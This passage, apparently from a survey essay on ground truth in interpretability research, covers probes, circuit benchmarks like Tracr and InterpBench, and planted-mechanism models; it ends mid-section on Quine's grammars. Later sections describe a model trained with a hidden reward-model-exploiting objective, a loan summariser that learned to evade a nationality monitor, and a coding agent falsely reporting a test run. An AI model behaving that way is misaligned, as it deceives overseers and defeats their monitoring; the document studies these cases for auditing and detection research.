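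Later tests mostly confirmed the gap between methods. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tested whether four public SAEs could separate a city's country from its continent. The SAEs' features were no better than individual neurons, and DAS performed much better. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found the same two results with *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models.

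Scores have since risen. *HyperDAS* (2025) used a second network to find the relevant tokens and features automatically and reported the best RAVEL results at the time, on Llama 3-8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) described a competition based on MIB in which methods that can use nonlinear transformations made large gains. These gains call for some caution, because giving a search more freedom also produced the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found in addition tasks. *HyperDAS* itself warned that a powerful method could insert new information into the model instead of finding what was there.

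Reported scores for SAEs have also risen. *SAEBench* (2025) made RAVEL one of its standard tests, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of about 72% for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. This isn't directly comparable with the 48.6% from 2024, because the model is different and SAEBench uses a trained selector to choose which SAE features to swap. Some of the improvement may come from the selector.

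### Places and dates

Latitude is a good candidate for a fact about the world that owes nothing to language. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of places, people, works and news stories, ran each name through Llama 2 models, and trained linear probes to predict the recorded position or date. The table shows the share of variation that the probes explained for names they had not encountered in training:

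| What the probe predicts | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probes with an extra layer did little better, so a linear probe captures nearly all the information that they could find.

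A probe's high score does not by itself show that the model has a map. Suppose the model's activations indicate only which country a place is in. A probe could learn from its training data that Turkey's latitude is about 39 degrees and predict that latitude for every Turkish place. Doing the same for every country would produce an excellent score on a world map, but the geometry would be in the probe, not in the model.

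To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 without examples from the country. For New York boroughs, it rose to 0.433, close to guessing. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not in the right spot. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

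RAVEL's probes also show the risk of memorisation. A classifier predicting a city's latitude was always right for cities from its training data, even in new sentences, but right only 18% of the time for new cities. It had to choose an exact value, which is much harder than giving an approximate one. Still, anyone who tested it only on familiar cities would have concluded that the model encodes latitude perfectly.

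As standards, these records compare well with protein structures. Surveyors measured Ankara's location, and it can be checked without a language model. That is arguably a better standard than the many protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. Someone has to choose a single point to represent the Caspian Sea, and the death dates of some ancient figures must be uncertain, but these are small problems. However, a protein model trained only on sequences can't have copied a structure from its training data, whereas Llama 2's training data probably included the coordinates of many cities. A good probe score is therefore weaker evidence that a language model worked out the geography for itself.

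The evidence from interventions is more limited. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2-7B whose weights resemble the probe for release dates. When the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", holding this neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. For places, they switched off individual neurons and looked at which predictions got worse the most. Switching off one neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons clearly affect what the model writes about geography, but the test doesn't show that the model uses latitude and longitude.

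*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a probe that can find curves and surfaces as well as straight directions. It also used the probe to steer Llama 2-7B, which tests more directly whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Characters in a line

A program can count characters without any database or measurement. In text with a fixed line width, the count determines where each line must end. If the limit is 40 characters, "Four score and seven years ago our" takes up 34. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more with its space, so it goes on a new line. A language model receives tokens, not characters, and has to infer both the count and the limit.

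Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the correct count at every token. A linear probe on an early layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, but this result alone does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

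That turned out to be wrong. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A probe that reads one direction can track steady progress along such a curve but miss its shape. The shape matters because attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width. When the two nearly match, the line is about to run out. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

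The researchers tested the count directly. Removing the six dimensions mainly harmed predictions where a new line should begin. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{c}$$

Changing only those six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line. No one has evidence nearly this strong that models use their representations of latitude.

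They also used their account to trick the model. Some of the heads that count from the start of a line also respond to "@@", which marks a position in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, as the team expected. With most of the 180 character pairs they tried, a new line remained the model's top prediction.

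The character count is as certain as a chess position, but knowing it was not enough to show the researchers what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first probes failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They made progress only after unsupervised features, similar to those from an SAE, suggested what the model was tracking. Othello researchers had the same trouble when they labelled discs "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "theirs". Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how the model infers the width from several earlier lines of different lengths.

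### True and false statements

Recorded facts also make it possible to look for truth itself. Researchers write statements whose truth they can check, train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones, and call the result a truth direction. The Gazi University record shows what can go wrong:

| Statement | True? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Gazi University is in Ankara | Yes | Yes |
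| Gazi University is in Glasgow | No | No |
| Gazi University is not in Ankara | No | Yes |
| Gazi University is not in Glasgow | Yes | No |

A probe trained on the first two statements could get a perfect score by learning to detect either truth or whether the names belong together. If it learned to detect matching names, it would get both statements with "not" wrong.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of these statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. One explanation is that the early layers encode the association between "Gazi University" and "Ankara", and the model processes "not"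 only later.

Language models may also differ in whether they have a consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes inconsistent results to the models rather than to weak probes, and argues that a simple probe is enough when a model represents truth distinctly. Probes trained on plain statements also transferred well to question answering.

Negated sentences are easy to write and their answers are undisputed, so here external ground truth exposed a mistake about what a probe was detecting. This works only for statements whose truth somebody has recorded. Even a probe that passed every such test would detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model is being deceptive, since a model can sincerely repeat a common error.

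## Language models with planted mechanisms

A parse tree, a textbook algorithm or a Wikidata entry can show what is true of a sentence or which answer is right, but not how a model produces its output. To have ground truth about the mechanism, researchers have to choose the mechanism first and then make a model that uses it. They then face the dilemma that forum writers described, between knowing a model's algorithm and keeping the model realistic.

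### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short, hand-written program into the weights of a transformer without training, so the model's mechanism is known. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

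One of their programs reads a string of letters and calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, so at position $i$ the output is

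$$\text{frac\_prevs}_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \text{is\_x}_j$$

For the string "xacx", the values are:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model uses 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x, and an attention head in the next layer writes frac_prevs. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

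For this model, researchers know which component computes each variable, where the model stores it, and what every number in the activations means. Chess and protein research provide no comparable knowledge of a model's internals, because chess positions and protein structures are facts about its input. Lindner and colleagues compare ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar object, and they offer compiled models as such objects.

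However, compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Each variable has its own dimension, so a method could succeed just by reading off the activations. To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed them into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix and freezing all the other weights. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A model that sorts numbers also stayed nearly perfect after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. Their average similarity to the original outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original model had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to record the place as a quantity along a single dimension. These changes took very little training, even though the training penalized departures from the original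 layer outputs. The researchers acknowledge that the program's labels were no longer exact ground truth for the compressed model.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers from scratch and made a known circuit part of each model's training objective. Of these models, 85 carry out small Tracr programs, and the other does a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task.

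The training turns the swap test from the XOR experiments into a target. Suppose the researchers assign is_x to the first MLP and frac_prevs to one of four attention heads in the next layer, leaving the other three heads unassigned. Training then penalises the model for three kinds of mistake:

1. It gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. It responds wrongly to a swap inside the circuit. If the MLP's activations for "axxa" replace those for "xacx", the model should average the marks 0, 1, 1, 0 and output 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, although the letters it received are still "xacx".
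3. Its answer changes after a swap outside the circuit, such as replacing an unassigned head's output with its output on another string.

The third penalty is new. For an unassigned component $V$, it is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input $b$, and the model $M$ processes $b$ with $V$'s activation taken from another input $s$. Without this penalty, a model can pass every swap inside the circuit while unassigned components do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened when they left it out. With it, they trained their 16 main models until every swap on the validation examples gave the right result.

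They therefore know which heads and MLPs matter and which variable each one carries, but not how a component encodes its variable, because the training only constrains whole components. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those in training. Even there it is open to doubt, because setting the unassigned components to zero changed the answers, although replacing them with their averages did not. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

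These models' weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do, since most of Tracr's are zero. But the ordinarily trained networks in this comparison are small transformers trained on the same small tasks. Apart from the Mary-and-John model, these models count, sort and match symbols, which has little to do with language.

### Compiled and discovered circuits under the same tests

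Researchers can use a known circuit to check whether their criteria for a good circuit are reasonable. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed three strict statistical tests and applied them to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers.

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should beat the full model about half the time.
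- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
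| Share of "x" so far | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated sequence | Discovered | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Complete a Python docstring | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choose a later year | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The others come from smaller transformers. The GPT-2 circuits still reproduce the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the Mary-and-John circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

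The compiled circuits show that the tests can be passed, which GPT-2 alone could not have shown. They don't show why the discovered circuits fail. The researchers who found those circuits may have chosen the wrong connections, or GPT-2 may spread the task so widely that no small circuit would pass. A compiled model can't settle which explanation is right, because it contains almost nothing except its circuit. Passing the equivalence and independence tests means only that they detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

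### Worse circuits with better scores

Most researchers choose between circuits by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the better one. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an obvious advantage.

Their main faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities $p_S$ match the full model's, $p_M$, on one set of prompts:

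$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A score of zero would be a perfect match. They then measured behaviour, $Q(S)$, on a separate set of prompts. For nearly all tasks, this is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ when

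$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

If $B$ agrees with the model on 98% of new prompts and $W$ on 93%, but $W$ has the higher faithfulness score, a researcher who relies on the score will wrongly publish $W$.

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with circuits found by people, including the Mary and John task. They made variants of each known circuit without using a search method, by swapping some of its parts for parts outside it. The usual procedure replaces the signals outside a circuit with signals from another prompt. Under this procedure, ranking the variants by faithfulness put 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the tasks with human-found circuits, and 0.7 to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

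They also ran four automated methods and compared the circuits that each one produced:

| Method | Misranked pairs, human-found tasks | Misranked pairs, InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 16.2% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, apart from ties, so the score is useful but makes many mistakes. Most of them are small. For these automated methods on the human-found tasks, the circuit the score preferred agreed with the model on 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer answers on average. Among the hand-made variants, half the misrankings on those tasks involved a gap of one point or less. On a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300, and some of these cases must be near-ties. The two measures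 can also disagree because a small change in probability may change the answer, as when a circuit moves "Mary" from 51% to 49%. But 333 of the 2,879 misrankings involved gaps of at least five points, and those are harder to dismiss.

Setting the outside signals to zero produced much worse errors. In one InterpBench model, the planted circuit matches the full model on 99.9% of answers. Yet in 72% of comparisons, a worse variant had a higher faithfulness score than the planted circuit. Those variants matched the full model on only about 39% of answers on average.

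This seems to happen because a circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Suppose a component outside the circuit always adds 5 to a certain activation, and a component in the circuit subtracts 5 before using it. If a researcher sets the outside component to zero, the circuit's component still subtracts 5, and the answer is wrong. A worse circuit that lacks this component avoids the error. InterpBench's training allows such constant contributions because swapping a constant changes nothing, which may be why zeroing did so much harm there.

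Geng and colleagues call the problem context distortion. To test for it, they took 100 misranked pairs from the automated methods and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the replaced signals, counted by receiving component, was enough. They tried up to 50 random restorations per case, and a restored signal may give a circuit information it should have computed itself. They therefore propose restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

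They also acknowledge that "better" here means better at reproducing answers, which a circuit could do without being the mechanism. In their own figures for each of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. Agreement with the model's answers therefore can't identify the planted circuit, a problem similar to the lack of a unique explanation in the XOR networks.

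### Explaining the planted components

Each component in an InterpBench model corresponds to part of a program, so researchers can also score explanations of what it does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. Each label has one of five roles and a short description. In the letter-counting model, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" because it marks each "x", and the attention head is an "aggregator" because it averages the marks. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, leaves out the Mary-and-John task, which an agent might remember from published papers.

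The researchers gave an agent the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It had to observe each component, propose a role and test the proposal by intervening on the model. They ran the agent with four language models:

| Language model | Correct roles | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
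| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

An agent that always guessed the most common role would be right for 44% of components, so the role figures are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models earned only a little over half the available credit on them. The grading was strict, though, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini each graded the descriptions and only the lower grade counted.

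An agent can't recall the answer when the mechanism is planted, but it can still guess it. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without giving it their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. The average circuit has only two components, which makes the task easier to guess than it would be in a large model.

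### A rule for buying cars

Researchers can also plant a rule in an ordinary language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

In one of their three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to buying it. The description covers ten properties: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price. The right answer comes from a randomly generated decision tree that uses between one and four of them. A tree of depth two might say:

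- If the car is new, buy it if it costs less than $60,000.
- If the car is used, buy it if it costs less than $45,000.

Each model trained on 100,000 examples and had to get more than 95% of new ones right. The researchers also controlled what the models said about their decisions. A third of the models learned to give the true reason, such as the car's condition and price. Another third learned to give a false one, such as its colour and number of seats, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no. This control matters because an interpretability tool can appear to work when asking the model would have been enough.

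An agent then received ten cars with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those cars. GPT-5.1 had to state the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other cars. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's answers across all three scenarios:

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
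| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave true explanations, asking them worked best. When they gave false explanations or none, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy over the ten examples alone.

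Gradients help because they measure what the decision depends on. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and let $e_t$ be the vector for token $t$. The importance of the token is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

This is large if a small change to the token's vector would shift the decision. Adding up $s_t$ over the tokens for "new" gives the importance of the car's condition. Relevance patching is a variant that propagates the gradient through the network differently. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the car models and found that whether a property was in the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the property and its value explained. For the SAE scores and a related method, the figure was at most 2.3%. Those methods' scores mostly reflected which properties the text mentioned, if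 they reflected anything.

The gains from gradients are still modest. The researchers included a comparison program that has no access to the model's internals. It uses only the ten examples and the fact that the rule is a decision tree, generating many trees that fit the examples and taking a vote. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, nearly as good as relevance patching, so knowing the form of the rule helped almost as much as access to the internals. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in naming the right properties. Without explanations, its F1 score for this was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten examples alone. Much of that advantage disappeared in the final predictions because the agent also had to work out the exact thresholds. For trees of depth four, every tool's predictions were right only 57 to 61% of the time.

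The SAE result may partly reflect which SAEs the researchers used. The SAEs came from an existing public collection for Gemma 2 and were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so they may have no feature for the new rule. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better.

Planting a rule this way makes the correct answer for every car known, along with the properties that determine it. It does not make the model's internal steps known. Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their models encode the rules as decision trees. The example above shows why that caution is necessary, since both branches of the tree fit into a single sum:

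$$\text{buy if} \quad \text{price} < 45{,}000 + 15{,}000 \times \text{new}$$

Here "new" is 1 for a new car and 0 for a used one. A model that selects a limit based on the car's condition gives the same answer for every car as a model that adds a bonus for newness. Pando therefore provides excellent ground truth about the task and which inputs matter, but the mechanism is still unknown, as it was for addition.

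### Hidden objectives

For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They taught the language model about many such errors, then trained it to exploit only some of them.

The model went on to exploit errors that this training had never rewarded. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than a list of habits, and "it does whatever it believes reward models prefer" is a reasonable summary of what it learned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public version so that others could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*,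 2025).

The researchers know the training data and have checked the behaviour, but they have no independent record of how the model represents its objective, or whether it has a single representation of it. A team can correctly identify the model's sycophancy toward reward models but misidentify the features or circuit responsible.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts, so an audit can succeed without any understanding of the model's internals. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

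### Whether the results transfer

A method could work on all these models and still fail on a real one. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Gupta and colleagues point out that each of their models does one small task, while a language model does a huge number at once, and that their models have too few features to test SAEs meaningfully. The fine-tuned models are more realistic, but researchers know less about their mechanisms.

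The usual reply is that artificial models are the easy case, so a method's failure on them is informative even if its success is not. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find accurate circuits in their models won't be faithful in the largest ones, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about auditing. This is the best reason to use planted mechanisms, since it is very hard to defend a method that can't find a circuit deliberately placed in a tiny network.

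Artificial models can be harder for some methods than naturally trained ones. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network to keep, although the two had done about equally well on circuits found by people. But when Gupta and colleagues inspected their models, they found unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every swap. Subnetwork probing, unlike ACDC, relies on gradients, so the result might come from the way they planted the circuits, and subnetwork probing might do better on an ordinary model. Before concluding anything from a failure, researchers need to check that its cause would also be present in a naturally trained network.

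Misranking also occurs in pretrained models. Any test that replaces signals outside a circuit changes what the circuit's components receive, whether or not somebody planted the circuit. When Geng and colleagues pooled the four automated methods, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench models and 18.0% in the pretrained ones, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and circuits differ.

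The success of Khan and colleagues' agent carried over less well to a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agent described eight components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4, and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had produced the best descriptions of the planted circuits. Gemini often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one that caused it. Ten components are a small sample, and the researchers had to determine the correct roles through their own interventions because Llama's circuit had no program that specified them.

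## The case for a difference in kind

Treebanks and databases refute the strict version of premise 2, but they don't record whether a language model is deceiving anyone, which is what developers most want to know.

### Labels for deception

A deception detector is any method for recognising when a model is deceiving someone, such as a probe on its activations. Testing a detector requires reliably labelled examples of deception and honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

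False statements are easy to find, but it is hard to show that one is strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened. A poker player's bluff is strategic, unlike the other two, because the player makes it for what the opponent will then believe, and would bet differently against someone who believed something else. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden is harder to place. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

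The same doubt arises about a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training task was narrow, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

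Fiction also makes it hard to label an answer as deceptive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines on stage deceives nobody. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to receive prompts like these in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the ratings don't show how Gemini interpreted the scene when it answered the president.

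A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, and a single message saying it could stop roleplaying almost always ended the MASK personas. The team concludes that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. This reading is reasonable, but a model that was lying consistently would also stick to its answer, so asking more questions is least reliable in the cases that matter.

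Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems:

| Workaround | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods instead of deception | Researchers still have to establish that the model believed otherwise |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known false belief into the model | The training sometimes fails, so researchers have to check the belief in the usual ways |
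| Study deception that occurs in realistic tasks | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Test on simple deception and hope the detector generalises | Nobody can confirm that it does without examples of strategic deception |

They think each of these has some value. Written reasoning was a sound source of labels for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. It would no longer be sound if later models could plan without writing anything down.

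All five face the problem of finding out what a model believes. We usually infer beliefs from desires and actions. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. We can take hunger and fear for granted in animals, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, a language model wants. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so there is no separate action to compare with its words.

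There may not always be a fact about exactly what a system believes, either. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that they left their keycard at home. We could say they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several such descriptions would predict their behaviour equally well, and perhaps none of them is the true content of the belief. Smith and colleagues adopt the view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Researchers who disagree about what a belief is may therefore label the same transcript differently.

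A chess position exists whether or not anyone writes it down, but a model may have no definite beliefs to record. This possibility is a much better argument for a difference in kind than a shortage of labelled text.

If a feature in a protein model seems to mark an unknown binding site, a laboratory can test the protein, whereas a language model's intention can be tested only by studying the model. This difference remains even though models in other domains, such as proteins, also contain many features without labels.

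A better reply is that the argument compares a fact about the input (the binding site) with a fact about the model (its intention). Nobody has an outside record of whether a chess model plans three moves ahead, either. A poker-playing network is a closer comparison. The record of a game shows that the network bet heavily on a weak hand, but not whether it did so because of what its opponent would believe or because such bets had been rewarded in training. This is the same question as the one about the dog, and it involves no language. Language models seem special here largely because they are the models whose intentions people worry about.

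Researchers can also build partial labels by varying what a model has reason to think about its listener and checking whether its statement changes, as with the sceptical dog owner. Smith and colleagues are also optimistic about agents that use software tools, because these agents' actions can contradict what they say. If a coding agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it didn't, the report was false, but the log doesn't show the agent's motive. Similarly, knowing how researchers trained a hidden objective into a model doesn't show how the model represents it. Smith and colleagues still expect strategic deception to be identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals.

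### How long the list of features is

Another argument is that nobody could list every property a sentence can have. A chessboard has 64 squares, so Karvonen and colleagues could list 768 facts about which piece stands where and score an SAE on every one. But a sentence can be sarcastic, out of date or borrowed from a film, and people keep inventing new categories.

But the chess list is short only because it stops at single squares. There are

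$$\frac{768 \times 767}{2} = 294{,}528$$

pairs of these facts and about 75 million sets of three, before we rule out impossible ones such as two pieces on the same square. Some of these combinations matter a great deal. A pin, for instance, involves an attacking piece, the piece it pins and a more valuable piece behind that. Players also use concepts that nobody has defined exactly, such as a king being unsafe. Protein functions are open-ended too, since biologists are still discovering them.

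So the length of the list can't separate language from the other domains. In chess, once someone defines a property exactly, a program can test any position for it, no matter how many other properties there are. In language, this works for the length of a line or a repeated name, but not for sarcasm. It doesn't work for "the king is unsafe" in chess either, unless someone replaces the phrase with a formula that other players might reject. Determinacy therefore differs between concepts within each domain as well as between domains.

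The concepts people use to describe a model's behaviour might also not match the features inside it. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another piece behind it. An opponent could sensibly prepare for these attacks. But if the program chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, each discovered attack may just be the best move the search found, and the program may have no feature for discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in quite this way, but their example shows that a pattern in behaviour needn't have a single internal cause. A model could therefore deceive people regularly without having a "deception" feature, and a probe couldn't find one even with perfect labels for the model's behaviour.

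### Two grammars that produce the same sentences

The third argument for a difference in kind is that linguistic labels come from theories. Surveyors measured the latitude of Ankara, but no instrument measures whether the root of a sentence is its main verb or its auxiliary, so the same sentence can have different trees in different treebanks.

W. V. Quine made a version of this point against Noam Chomsky's linguistics. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Native English speakers never learned either grammar, so Quine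 asks what it could mean to say that they really use one rather than the other.

A tiny language shows how this can happen. Let $N$ be a noun ("dogs" or "cats") and $V$ a verb ("chase" or "see"), and let $S$ be a sentence. Consider these two grammars:

$$\text{Grammar 1:}\quad S \to N\,P, \quad P \to V\,N$$

$$\text{Grammar 2:}\quad S \to Q\,N, \quad Q \to N\,V$$

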